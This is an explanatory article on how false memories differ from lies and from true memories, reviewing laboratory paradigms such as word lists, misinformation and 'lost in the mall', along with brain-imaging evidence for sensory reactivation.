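# Telling True Memories from False Ones in the Brain, and Why Lie Detection Misses Sincere Errors

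## Lies, errors and false memories

A false memory is a sincerely held memory of something that did not happen or happened differently. Psychologists have produced false memories in the laboratory since the 1970s, largely because courts depend on witnesses. Over the last two decades, neuroscientists have tried to tell them from true ones by recording brain activity. Lie detection instead targets deception, a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A person who reports a false memory makes no such attempt.

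Suppose a car runs a stop sign and hits a cyclist, and two people tell the police it was a yield sign. One is the driver's friend, who remembers the stop sign well but wants to keep the driver out of trouble. The other is a passer-by who also saw the stop sign, but has since read a news report that mentioned a yield sign and now remembers seeing one. The friend is lying, while the passer-by has made a sincere error, which is a false statement that the speaker believes.

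Philosophers build this difference into the definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it the "untruthfulness condition", which requires a liar to say something they believe to be false. Some writers, including Hugo Grotius, also require the statement to actually be false. A statement can be true or false, and the speaker can believe it to be true or false, which gives four cases.

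| | Speaker believes the statement | Speaker believes it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | Accurate, honest report | Attempted lie that happens to be true |
| **Statement is false** | Sincere error (the passer-by) | Ordinary lie (the driver's friend) |

The top right cell is for true statements meant to deceive. The friend would have made one if they had misremembered the junction and the sign really had been a yield sign.

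The table leaves out intention, which usually accompanies disbelief but need not. An actor on stage says false things without deceiving anyone, and a witness can mislead the police with only true statements by omitting the important fact. Any testimony therefore raises three questions: is the statement true, does the speaker believe it, and does the speaker intend to deceive? Answering one does not settle the others. A deception test might distinguish the friend from the passer-by but still fail to distinguish the passer-by from a witness who remembers the stop sign correctly.

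### Remembering as reconstruction

Psychologists usually divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, and Lentoor (2023), in *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories*, traces errors to all three. During encoding, the brain combines what the senses deliver with what the person already knows. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, helps bind the parts of an episode together, and if the binding is weak, a detail can later become attached to the wrong episode. During storage, the brain integrates the new memory with older knowledge, and for some time other information can interfere with it. Retrieval brings the memory back into awareness.

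People remember an event by rebuilding it, rather than replaying a recording. They use whatever fragments survive, general knowledge of how such events go, and sometimes things they learned afterwards. The result can feel seamless. Lentoor's everyday examples of false memories are remembering that you took your pills, or switched off the stove, when you did not. These are not lies, because no one produces them on purpose.

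Two theories of how the rebuilding goes wrong recur in the research. According to the source monitoring framework, people judge where a memory came from partly by its qualities, so they can mistake a vivid, detailed and plausible image for something they perceived, even if they only imagined it or heard about it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store two records of an experience, one of its surface details and one of its gist, or general meaning. The detailed record fades sooner, and once it has gone, anything that fits the gist can seem familiar enough to be mistaken for a memory. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, point out that fuzzy-trace theory explains a wrong detail well but has trouble with an entirely invented event, because there is no earlier gist for it to fit.

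### Producing false memories in the laboratory

In most experiments, people study some items, then see a mixture of studied and unstudied ones and call each "old" or "new". Calling a studied item old is a hit, and calling an unstudied item old is a false alarm. To get enough false alarms, experimenters include lures, which are unstudied items that resemble the studied ones.

The most familiar version uses lists of related words and is named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. Participants study words such as *bed*, *dream*, *nightmare* and *night*, which all relate to a theme word, *sleep*, that is not on the list. Many later remember it as being on the list. Pérez-Mata and Diges put false recall of the theme word at up to 50% and false recognition at up to 80%, though researchers reached these levels under extreme conditions, such as dividing participants' attention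 while they studied. Participants also volunteer details about the missing word, such as whether a man or a woman spoke it and roughly where in the list it came.

Families of similar shapes or pictures can also produce false memories, with little help from language. An experimenter might draw an abstract shape, distort it to make a set of variants, show participants some of them and hold back others as lures. With photographs, participants might study ten different teapots and then be tested on an eleventh. These items resemble each other mainly in how they look, which suits research on the visual areas of the brain, and the experimenter can control how similar the lure is to the studied items.

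The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus devised a laboratory version of the passer-by's mistake. Participants watch a traffic accident at a junction with a stop sign. Afterwards, some of them read a narrative or answer a questionnaire that mentions a yield sign instead. When asked to choose which of the two signs they saw, these participants pick the yield sign more often than the others do. Later experimenters added confidence ratings, reaction times and questions about where each detail came from, but according to Pérez-Mata and Diges, none of these measures has separated what people saw from what was suggested to them. The procedure matters for brain research because participants saw the true detail in a picture and read the false one in words. If remembering reactivates the sensory areas involved in the original experience, true and false memories should differ there.

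### Lost in the mall

Remembering an event that never happened is a more serious error than misremembering a word or a road sign. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell reported that they had induced this error. They told 24 people that, according to a relative, they had got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, and six came to report some memory of it. Textbooks and expert witnesses have relied on this small study ever since. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated it in Ireland with five times as many people and an analysis plan they had published in advance.

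Each of their 123 participants, aged 18 to 57, took part with an older relative, who supplied true stories from the participant's childhood and described a typical family shopping trip. The researchers used the shopping details to write a false story in which the child gets lost, cries, and finds the family again with an elderly woman's help. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each story, then discussed the stories in two video interviews one to two weeks apart. The interviewers were friendly but pressed for more ("Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you").

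Trained coders then judged the answers and found at least a partial memory of the invented event in 15% of participants at the written stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Most of these memories were partial; only 8% of participants had what the coders called a full one. When the interviewer asked participants directly, 14% said that they remembered the event, and another 52% said that they did not remember it but believed it had happened.

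Participants with a coded false memory also rated it less clear than their memories of real events, at about 3 out of 10 against 6. When the researchers revealed that one of the stories was fake, 85% of all participants picked the right one, though some may have done so by elimination, since many of the true stories were family favourites. Mock jurors were worse at recognising the false events. The team showed interview extracts to 1,006 of them, without warning them that any story might be false, and they judged that the speaker was remembering the invented event in 39% of cases. Even when the speaker had claimed neither to remember the event nor to believe it had happened, 58% of jurors thought that it had.

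In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin dispute that 35% is a rate of false *memory*. They checked the transcripts of the 43 people behind that figure for six core details of the invented story and found that, on average, these people explicitly recalled fewer than two. The central detail, being lost, was missing from 20% of the supposedly full memories and 58% of the partial ones. About half of the 43 had described a similar experience that may well have been real. In their Scientific American article, *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin stress that these people clearly distinguished that experience from the story the researchers had suggested. They would count five false memories, or 4% of the sample.

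Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, answered that remembering is reconstruction, so a false memory should contain scraps of real experience. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats every real scrap as proof of a true memory, but it does not address transcripts in which the person never mentions being lost. Murphy and Greene criticized the choice of details, according to Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*. They noted that one of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned, and that a simple count gives the shop's name as much weight as being lost. Neither side's coding is very reliable. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, observe that agreement between coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell as low as 0.60 in the replication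 and 0.49 in the reanalysis, when psychologists normally want 0.7 or 0.8. The 14% who themselves said they remembered the event is probably the most useful figure for what people sincerely remember, since it does not depend on a coder's reading.

Even that figure may include a few reports made out of politeness rather than sincere error. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) followed the same participants after the interviewers had told them the truth. In a survey three days later, 17% said that they had definitely or probably exaggerated or "gone along with" the interviewer. Belief in the event fell at once from 52% to 7%. Memories declined more slowly, with 14% of participants reporting one before the debriefing, 11% just after it and 6% in the survey. Of the six people who still remembered the event by then, four no longer believed it had happened. The psychologist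 Jean Piaget likewise reported that he kept a vivid picture of a kidnapper attacking him as a small child, long after he had learned that his nanny had made the story up. Someone who says "I can still see it, but I know it never happened" has a false image in mind but makes no false statement about the past. The columns of the table above therefore concern what speakers accept as fact, regardless of what they picture.

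### Recording the brain

Pérez-Mata and Diges know of no study that has recorded brain activity for memories implanted in this way. One obstacle is that the procedure produces at most one false memory per person, while the usual recording methods need dozens. The brain evidence comes instead from studies that use words, shapes and slides.

Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue receives more oxygen than it uses, which slightly alters the magnetic signal that the scanner measures. The scanner measures this signal in many thousands of cubes of tissue called voxels, each a few millimetres across and containing hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. The blood response is slow, peaking around five seconds after the activity that caused it.

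A single reading is very noisy, so researchers usually compare two conditions. They average the signal over many trials of each kind, subtract one average from the other, and check whether the difference recurs across a group of people. Subtracting false alarms from hits suits the study of true and false memories, because the person answers "old" in both cases but is correct only in the hits. The coloured patches on published brain images generally mark such differences between averages.

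Electroencephalography, which records electrical activity from the scalp, locates brain activity poorly but times it to the millisecond. Researchers average the voltage that follows each test item and look for differences between old and new items. Pérez-Mata and Diges describe three such differences. Researchers link an early frontal one, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, to a feeling of familiarity; one over the parietal lobe, at roughly 400 to 800 milliseconds, to recollecting details; and a later one at the right front of the head to checking the result. Word-list experiments have produced inconsistent findings on how these signals behave in true and false recognition.

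A classifier sorts recordings one at a time. Researchers train a program on many recordings labeled, for example, "hit" or "false alarm", and the program finds the combination of voxels or voltages that best separates the labels. They then test it on new recordings, because a program with thousands of voxels available can fit pure noise. The choice of labels matters as much as the program. An item has an objective status (whether it is old or new) and a subjective one (whether the person experiences it as old or new). In ordinary memory tests the two mostly agree, so a classifier that separates old items from new ones may be tracking either.

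Researchers often score a classifier by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A brain region can show a clear average difference between true and false memories and still classify single memories poorly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a region responds more strongly to true memories than to false ones by half a standard deviation of its trial-to-trial scatter. With 100 trials of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(2/100), or about 0.14 standard deviations. The two averages then lie more than three standard errors apart, and few researchers would doubt the effect. But if single-trial responses follow bell curves of the same width in both conditions, the AUC is only Φ(0.5/√2), or 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Given one true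 memory and one false one, a classifier relying on this region would rank them wrongly about 36% of the time.

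## Why a true memory should reactivate the senses more

Most attempts to tell true memories from false ones in the brain start from the sensory reactivation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, remembering a real event brings back some of the activity the event produced in the brain's sensory areas, and a false memory brings back less. Schacter, Gaesser and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroimaging of True, False, and Imaginary Memories*, trace the idea to earlier experiments without scanners, in which people reported more sensory detail for things they had really perceived. In one, participants listened to lists of related words. They later remembered more about the sound of words they had heard than of theme words they only thought they had heard.

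### From experience to reactivation

Suppose a witness sees a stop sign at a junction. The sign's colour, edges and lettering produce a pattern of activity in the witness's visual areas. The hippocampus binds this pattern to the rest of the episode, such as the screech of brakes. When a cue such as a question from the police later revives part of the episode, the hippocampus helps restore other parts, including some of the visual activity. In the University of Missouri-Columbia's *Telling the Truth About "False" Memory* (2000), the psychologist Monica Fabiani says that "memories of events that never occurred have no sensory information to reactivate". A witness who saw no yield sign at that junction, for example, never formed the corresponding pattern, so no cue can restore it.

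Brain-scanning studies support the claim that cues restore sensory activity. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Memory Distortion* (Schacter and Slotnick, 2004) reviews experiments in which remembering pictures reactivated visual areas, remembering sounds reactivated auditory areas, and remembering sequences of movements reactivated motor areas.

A false memory may also have some sensory content to restore. A person who reads about a yield sign may picture one, and almost everyone has seen real yield signs elsewhere. A lure in an experiment resembles things the participant did study. Some false memories do come with clear sensory activity, so the hypothesis is more plausible as a claim that true memories carry more sensory activity than false ones on average.

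Activity in the hippocampus is a poor way to tell true memories from false ones, because false memories seem to depend on the hippocampus too. Schacter and Slotnick describe patients with amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. These patients recognize fewer studied words than healthy people, but they also falsely recognize fewer theme words, probably because they retain only a weak record of the gist. The hippocampus is also active when people imagine things. In one experiment that Schacter, Gaesser and colleagues describe, the right hippocampus was more active while people constructed an imagined future event than while they recalled a past one. The researchers suggested that imagining takes extra work to link details from different episodes.

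### The sound of words

*Neuroanatomical Correlates of Veridical and Illusory Recognition Memory* (Schacter, Reiman and colleagues, 1996) was the first study to compare true and false recognition in a brain scanner. It used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow by detecting mildly radioactive water injected into the blood. Twelve young women listened to 24 lists of 20 related words. After a ten-minute break, they read words on a screen in the scanner and called each one old or new. They called 68% of the studied words old, along with 58% of the theme words and 33% of unrelated words.

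Compared with looking at a cross, both studied words and theme words increased blood flow beside the left hippocampus. Only the studied words increased it in a left temporoparietal region, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Earlier research had linked this region to processing speech sounds and holding them in mind. Since participants had heard the studied words but not the theme words, the researchers suggested that the extra activity reflected a memory of sound. All the test words appeared silently on a screen, so sound during the test could not explain the difference. The researchers also considered whether the region was responding to meaning, but then the theme words should have activated it too.

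The evidence was fairly weak. The direct comparison between studied words and theme words gave a z-score of 2.62, barely above the threshold of 2.58. The researchers had not adjusted this threshold for the many places in the brain they tested, although they had predicted a difference in this one. Each scan also lasted a minute and covered twelve words of a single kind, so the theme-word scan mixed words that participants falsely recognized with words they rejected. The study therefore compared kinds of words more directly than it compared true and false memories.

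Grouping the words by kind caused another problem, which Johnson, Nolde and colleagues (1997) investigated with scalp electrodes in *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory*. Nine participants saw the test words in blocks of twelve of the same kind, as in the PET study, and another nine saw all the kinds mixed together. Both groups called theme words old about as often as studied words, or more often. The voltages during true and false recognition differed in the blocked group, especially over the front of the head, but were nearly the same in the mixed group.

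Johnson and colleagues attribute this to what people look for in their memories. In a mixed test, a word that fits a studied theme stands out from the unrelated words, and people can answer "old" on that basis. In a run of twelve theme words, every word fits equally well, so people have more reason to look for a specific detail, such as the sound of the speaker's voice. The brain recordings would then depend on how people search their memories as well as what they have stored.

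At the electrodes nearest the left temporoparietal region, the response that stood out in the blocked group was to theme words that participants had correctly rejected. If the same thing happened in the scanner, the PET difference may have come largely from these rejected lures. Johnson and colleagues treat the electrode finding as tentative because it rests on few trials. Each group had nine people, so their failure to find a difference in the mixed test is not strong evidence that none exists.

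Functional MRI allowed researchers to mix the words and still analyse each kind separately. When Schacter and other colleagues did this in 1997, they found no region that responded more to true recognition, not even the left temporoparietal region. Roberto Cabeza and colleagues then gave participants more to perceive while studying the words. They watched videos in which a man read half the words and a woman read the rest, and tried to remember who had said what. At test, studied words produced more activity than theme words in part of the left parietal lobe and in the parahippocampal gyrus, a region next to the hippocampus that researchers associate with context. The hippocampus responded about equally to both.

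A Japanese team led by Nobuhito Abe found the left temporoparietal difference again in 2008, according to Schacter, Gaesser and colleagues. *Introduction to the special issue* (Fandakova and Dennis, 2024) summarizes a more recent experiment in which a late voltage over the left centre and back of the head was larger when people recognized words correctly than when they recognized them falsely. The difference is therefore probably real, but with words it is small and depends on the procedure. It seems easiest to find when the original experience was rich in sensory detail or the test pushes people to search for such detail.

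### A trace on one side of the head

A word's sound is hard to separate from its meaning, since anyone who reads *needle* can also imagine hearing it. Fabiani, Michael Stadler and Peter Wessels avoided this problem in 2000 by using a sensory detail unrelated to a word's meaning. They showed each list of related words either to the left or to the right of where participants were looking. Signals from each half of the visual field first reach the opposite half of the brain. During the test, the researchers showed every word in the centre, so nothing on the screen indicated the original side.

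Even so, according to Schacter and Slotnick, studied words produced a response between 210 and 700 milliseconds after the word that was stronger over the side of the head opposite the word's original position. Theme words produced no such response, although participants falsely recognized many of them. The words related to each theme word had all appeared on one side, but this association alone produced no detectable response.

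Rieck and Verhaeghen, in *False memory and aging*, describe a calculation that isolates this kind of trace. Let *L* and *R* be the voltages at matching electrodes on the left and right of the head. For words studied on the right, take *L* − *R*. For words studied on the left, take *R* − *L*. Then average the two results:

trace = ½[(*L* − *R*) for words studied on the right + (*R* − *L*) for words studied on the left]

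The subtractions remove activity that is equal on both sides. A constant imbalance, such as extra activity on the left from language processing, enters the average once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The remaining activity depends on where the word originally appeared.

Rieck and Verhaeghen tried a similar experiment with younger and older adults, but after they discarded noisy recordings, only seven younger and five older participants remained. They found no clear trace for theme words or for studied words. Because they could not detect the effect even for studied words, where it should have been present, their experiment is weak evidence about whether false memories lack it. The method also yields few theme words, since each list has only one. In their design, a participant could contribute at most 12 theme words for each side, compared with 36 studied words.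 The average for theme words is therefore noisier, and a weak trace could go unnoticed.

In a related experiment that Gabriele Gratton and colleagues published in 1997, participants could not reliably say which side they had originally seen an item on. The scalp response may therefore have preserved a detail that people could not report.

### Shapes in early and later visual areas

In 2004 Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter used fMRI to look for a visual trace, with families of similar abstract shapes as the test material. They analysed data from twelve Harvard students. In each of three rounds, students studied 144 shapes, nine from each of 16 families, for two and a half seconds each. Each family appeared to the left or right of a central cross, and students tried to remember every shape and its position while keeping their eyes on the cross.

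The test shapes then appeared in the centre, in mixed order. They included two studied shapes from each family, two related shapes the students had not seen, and an equal number of new shapes from other families. Students judged whether each shape was old and on the left, old and on the right, or new, and said whether they were sure. They gave "old" responses to 63.7% of studied shapes, 55.6% of related shapes and 26.2% of new ones.

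The students therefore had some ability to distinguish studied shapes from related ones, but not much. Their speed, confidence and memory for location did not help separate true recognition from false. They took about 2.2 seconds to answer in both cases. They were sure of 48% of their answers about studied shapes and 46% of those about related shapes. The correct side for a related shape was the one on which its family had appeared. Students chose the correct side 74% of the time for studied shapes and 73% for related ones, so remembering the side did not show that a student had seen that particular shape.

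Slotnick and Schacter found a clearer difference in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists often refer to parts of the cortex by their Brodmann area (BA) number. BA17, at the back of the brain, is the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and BA18 lies next to it. These early areas process features such as edges, orientation and colour. Later areas in the visual pathway, including BA19 and BA37, help to process whole objects.

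True recognition produced more activity than false recognition in BA17 and BA18, but similar activity in BA19 and BA37. This pattern makes sense if a related shape resembles the studied ones in overall form but differs in its exact contours. Areas that respond to whole objects would then respond to it much as they do to a studied shape, while areas that respond to local features would be better able to detect the difference.

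When students mistakenly called related shapes old, the early areas were more active than when they correctly rejected new shapes, but less active than when they saw studied shapes. True and false recognition therefore differed in the average strength of this activity, as the more cautious version of the hypothesis predicts.

Okado and Stark (2003) had found a similar difference with a more everyday error. Their participants saw pictures of some objects and only imagined others. Visual areas at the back of the brain were more active when people correctly remembered seeing a picture than when they falsely remembered seeing one they had imagined. Researchers have since disputed the neat division between early and later visual areas. Fandakova and Dennis cite newer studies that found activity in early visual areas during false memories too, and they consider the role of these areas an open question.

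### A signal without recognition

Slotnick and Schacter next compared the studied shapes that students recognized with the ones they failed to recognize, and this comparison changes the interpretation of the early visual difference. If the extra activity in BA17 and BA18 were part of consciously remembering a shape, it should be stronger for the recognized shapes. The researchers could test this because students had called more than a third of the studied shapes new.

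Later visual areas were more active for studied shapes that students recognized than for those they missed, as one would expect of conscious recognition. In the early areas, missed shapes also produced more activity than new shapes, and the researchers found no region there where recognized shapes produced more than missed ones. The table summarizes the results.

| What the student saw and answered | Early visual areas (BA17, BA18) | Later visual areas (BA19, BA37) |
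|---|---|---|
| Studied shape, called "old" (true recognition) | Raised | Raised |
| Studied shape, called "new" (missed) | Raised to a similar level | Lower than for true recognition |
| Related shape, called "old" (false recognition) | Raised, but less than for true recognition | Raised to a similar level as true recognition |

In this experiment, activity in the later areas matched how the student experienced a shape, while activity in the early areas more closely matched whether the student had actually seen it before. A second experiment, with twelve new participants and no related shapes, showed the same pattern for recognized and missed shapes.

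Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the early signal was probably a form of priming, in which an earlier encounter with something changes how a person processes it the next time. Patients with severe amnesia can show normal priming for things they do not recognize, which suggests that priming does not depend on conscious memory.

One objection is that students might have had a faint conscious memory of the missed shapes and narrowly decided to answer "new". The researchers therefore looked separately at misses in which students were sure of their answer. These produced about as much early visual activity as the uncertain misses, as the priming account predicts. But only eight participants in the first experiment and seven in the second had enough trials for this analysis, and the difference between sure misses and new shapes reached the usual level of statistical significance only when the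 researchers combined the two experiments. The check therefore weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

Another difficulty is that priming usually reduces brain activity. A familiar word or picture tends to produce a smaller response the second time. Slotnick and Schacter replied that earlier studies had found increases for unfamiliar faces and for drawings of novel objects, which are closer to abstract shapes. *An attention account of neural priming* (2017) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, an unfamiliar shape appeared just before a letter in the same place. People identified the letter more accurately when the shape was repeated than when it was new. Repeated shapes may therefore attract attention, which may account for some of the extra visual activity. That activity would still depend on having seen the shape before, so this explanation does not remove the difference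 between studied shapes and lures.

Slotnick and Schacter (2006), in *The nature of memory related activity in early visual areas*, tested the priming account more directly with the same set of shapes. They asked participants to judge whether the lines inside each shape sloped upwards or downwards, but not to remember anything. Participants did this first for one set of shapes and later for a mixture of repeated, related and new ones. Early visual areas again responded more to repeated shapes than to related ones, but later areas did not. Some participants may have noticed the repetitions, but the result shows that the early signal does not require a deliberate attempt to remember.

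### Evidence that its owner cannot consult

If the priming account is right, people may have little or no conscious access to the activity that best separated their true memories from their false ones. Slotnick and Schacter argued that if the students had had access to it, they would have used it to reject the related shapes, but the students accepted more than half of them. This argument is weak by itself, because a person could be fully aware of a signal and still gain little from it if it varies widely from one shape to the next.

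The missed shapes provide a better argument. If the early visual response had influenced the students' decisions, they would have been more likely to call a shape "old" when it produced a strong response. Recognized shapes would then have shown a stronger average response than missed ones. The researchers found no such difference in either experiment. Each experiment had only twelve people, so they could have overlooked a small difference, and they allowed that students might have had some conscious access to the response. Such access might explain why students called studied shapes "old" eight percentage points more often than related ones. The researchers also suggested that people might have more access in a test that made them examine visual details more carefully.

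A student who says "I saw that shape" about a lure believes the statement, and careful introspection may turn up nothing to contradict it. Yet the student's early visual areas respond less strongly, on average, than they would to a shape the student had studied. The brain can thus contain evidence against a memory without the person being able to detect that evidence. The evidence bears only on whether the statement is true, not on whether the student is sincere.

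A priming signal would be hard to use outside the laboratory, however, because it depends on showing the person the original item again. Slotnick and Schacter noted that earlier experiments in which people studied pictures but saw only words at test had not found reactivation in early visual areas. They attributed this to the mismatch between pictures and words, since visual priming depends on how closely an item resembles what the person saw the first time. When Elizabeth Kensinger and Schacter later used object names as cues, the activity that distinguished correct memories of pictures appeared in parietal regions, including the precuneus on the brain's inner surface.

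Investigators could show photographs of both signs to the passer-by who remembers a yield sign. But anyone who uses the roads has seen each kind many times, so a response to either photograph could come from any of those occasions. Slotnick and Schacter's students, by contrast, had never seen the shapes before the experiment, and the researchers recorded every shape each student studied.

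## When false memories reactivate the senses too

The students in Slotnick and Schacter's study showed some early visual activity even for related shapes that they wrongly recognized. A false memory can involve sensory activity because it resembles real experiences, because the person once pictured the event, or because the person really saw or heard the misinformation behind it.

### Resemblance to everything studied

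Some theories of memory hold that people compare a test word with everything they studied, rather than looking up one stored copy. The word feels old if its partial matches add up to enough. Zhifang Ye and colleagues looked for this total match in brain activity in 2016, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple interactive memory representations underlie the induction of false memory*, later used the same measure. It starts from the pattern of activity that a test word *t* produces across the voxels of a brain region. The researchers correlate this pattern with the one that each studied word *s* produced during study, and average the results:

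match(*t*) = [*r*(*t*, *s*₁) + *r*(*t*, *s*₂) + … + *r*(*t*, *s*ₙ)] / *n*

Here *r* is the correlation between two patterns and *n* is the number of studied words. A made-up example shows how a lure can score well even though the person never studied it. Suppose a studied word correlates 0.20 with its own earlier pattern, 0.05 with each of the seven other words on its list, and zero with words on other lists. Its correlations add up to 0.55. A lure has no earlier pattern of its own, but if it correlates 0.05 with each of the eight words on the list, its total is 0.40, nearly three-quarters of the studied word's total.

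According to Zhu and colleagues, Ye's team found that a high match in the frontal and parietal cortex accompanied both true and false memories, while a high match in the visual cortex accompanied only true memories of words that people had studied on a screen.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the sense through which people learned the words. Of 59 people, 29 read nine lists of eight related words and 30 heard them, and everyone took the test on a screen. With each group's false alarms to unrelated words subtracted, listeners accepted 47% of lures and 71% of studied words, compared with 39% and 81% for readers. In the left middle frontal gyrus, a high match again accompanied both true and false memories in both groups. In areas at the sides of the visual cortex, it accompanied only the readers' true memories. Lures that people accepted matched no better there than lures they rejected.

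The finding about true memories is harder to interpret than the one about lures. The researchers compared studied words that people recognized with unrelated words that they rejected, so the two sets differed both in whether people had studied them and in the answer people gave. Another visual area, the lingual gyrus, also showed a higher match for true memories in the listeners, who had not seen the words during study, so something other than replayed vision must have contributed there.

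Zhu and colleagues suggest that a lure normally produces a strong match in the frontal cortex and a weak one in the visual cortex, and that this conflict prompts the prefrontal cortex to check further. Listeners have no useful visual match, so they would check less and accept more lures. If this is right, the brain makes some use of the kind of visual evidence that Slotnick and Schacter thought their students could barely consult. But listeners also relied more on the words' meanings, which could have produced the extra errors without any change in checking.

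Some evidence about meaning comes from the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. Martin Chadwick and colleagues reported in 2016 that the similarity between this region's activity patterns for related words predicts false memories. Zhu and colleagues found that these patterns were more alike when people heard the word lists than when they read them.

The temporal pole is not a sensory area, so with words, gist can make a false memory resemble a true one without involving the senses much. With pictures, gist also affects activity in the visual cortex. Fandakova and Dennis describe an experiment by Catherine Carpenter and Dennis (2024) in which younger and older adults studied scenes such as a bathroom. At test, objects from the scene and unseen objects that would fit in a bathroom produced more similar activity than objects that did not belong there. The researchers saw this in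 regions that deal with general knowledge and also throughout the early and later visual areas.

### Imagined pictures

People also confuse what they imagined with what they saw. In an experiment published in 2004, which Straube (2012) reviews in *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes*, Brian Gonsalves and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read words that named objects. The precuneus and inferior parietal regions were more active for words whose objects people later wrongly claimed to have seen than for words that led to no such error. The precuneus seems to take part in visual imagery, so people had probably pictured those objects more vividly. But the precuneus also does other things, so the activity might have had another cause.

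Gonsalves and colleagues made these recordings while the false memory was forming. Okado and Stark's experiment gives some idea of what happens when it is retrieved. When their participants claimed to have seen a picture of an object they had only imagined, the primary visual cortex was more active than when they correctly rejected a new word. Karanian and Slotnick (2017), in *False memories for shape activate the lateral occipital complex*, point out that imagining the picture may itself have activated this area during study. In that case the false memory restored visual activity that really had occurred, as a true memory would, and the person was wrong only about its source.

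False memories do not reliably reactivate the senses. Stephan-Otto and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures*, showed 26 adults the names of common items, some with a picture and some without, and later asked which had come with one. False memories of pictures produced no significant activity at recall in the group as a whole. Activity did differ between the seven people who scored high on visual imagery and the nine who scored low, but in frontal and parietal areas rather than visual ones. With so few people, this difference may not replicate. Evidence from the study phase fits Gonsalves's result better. Pavela, Haldeman and Legault-Wittmeyer (2025), in *Disentangling False Memories*, report that in the same experiment visual areas were more active while people read words that they later misremembered as pictures.

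### Misinformation from another sense

Craig Stark, Yoko Okado and Elizabeth Loftus (2010) studied false memories that came from misinformation. *The Neural Basis of True Memory and False Memory for Visual Features* (Karanian, 2017) summarizes their experiment. Participants watched short picture stories and, a day later, heard an account that they thought was truthful but that contradicted some of the details. In the scanner, they judged whether sentences described the original stories accurately. True memories produced more activity than false ones in the early visual areas BA17 and BA18. False memories based on the spoken account produced activity in BA22 and BA42, which process sound and language.

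This result is among the best support for the sensory reactivation hypothesis, but it also shows that false memories can involve sensory reactivation. Participants had really heard the false detail but attached that experience to the wrong event. Remembering the detail seems to have brought back some of the brain activity from hearing it. The researchers could tell the two kinds of memory apart partly because participants had seen the true details and heard the false ones. If the misinformation had been a doctored photograph, both kinds of memory would have been visual.

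Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, compared activity patterns from the original event with patterns from the later misinformation and from the memory test. In frontal, parietal and inferior temporal cortex, the original patterns returned more strongly when people went on to remember the truth. No region showed stronger reactivation of the original patterns for false memories. The researchers concluded that true memories depended on reactivating the original information, and that the two versions had not simply blurred together. These results suggest that the activity distinguishing true memories extends well beyond the early sensory areas.

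People also differ in how well they resist misinformation. Fandakova and Dennis describe work by Alexander Ratzan and colleagues (2023), who tested 71 people and then scanned some of them at rest. Misinformation interfered less with the memories of people whose medial temporal lobes and visual cortex had more closely coordinated activity. Ratzan and colleagues think these people may be better at recalling visual details, but the correlation cannot show that because the scans were not taken during a memory task.

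### Motion, shape and location

Jessica Karanian and Scott Slotnick suspected that earlier experiments had found little sensory activity in false memories because those memories contained too little sensory detail. They therefore set out to produce false memories of a particular visual feature and look for activity in the brain region that processes it.

In the first experiment, twelve students studied abstract shapes to the left or right of centre, some still and some moving along an arc. At test, each shape appeared motionless in the centre, and the students said whether it had been moving before. They answered "moving" for 65.5% of the shapes that had moved and 27.3% of those that had not. They said they specifically remembered the shape, rather than just knowing the answer, for 80% of their true memories of motion and 63% of their false ones.

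Karanian and Slotnick looked at MT+, a visual region that responds to movement. It was more active when students correctly remembered that a shape had moved than when they forgot. False memories of motion produced no detectable increase, and a direct comparison also showed more activity in motion areas for true memories than for false ones. The researchers then repeated the analysis without four students whose true memories had felt much more detailed than their false ones. The remaining eight reported specifically remembering about equally often for true and false memories (77% and 75%), and the brain results were the same.

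False memories of motion did activate Broca's area, which is involved in language. Karanian and Slotnick suggest that students sometimes attached the verbal label "moving" to a still shape. If so, a false memory can feel detailed without the matching sensory activity.

MT+ may still respond weakly during false memories. With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a weak response, and the average response when students wrongly answered "moving" came close to statistical significance (p = 0.057). The false memories also activated BA18, an early visual area, so they did involve visual activity, though not detectably in MT+, the region that processes the motion students misremembered.

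The next experiment, on shape, had a different result. Fourteen students studied shapes of different colours, each either intact or scrambled into small pieces. In the test, they saw only a disc in the shape's colour and said whether the shape had been intact. Answering "intact" about a scrambled shape counted as a false memory. Karanian and Slotnick examined the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a group of visual areas that helps people perceive whole shapes and objects. Parts of it were more active when students falsely remembered an intact shape than when they correctly remembered a scrambled one.

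Priming is an unlikely explanation in this experiment. The lures in Slotnick and Schacter's experiment resembled studied shapes and might have produced some visual activity for that reason alone. In this experiment, the disc had no details of the original shape for the visual system to respond to, and both the errors and the correct answers were about scrambled shapes from the study phase.

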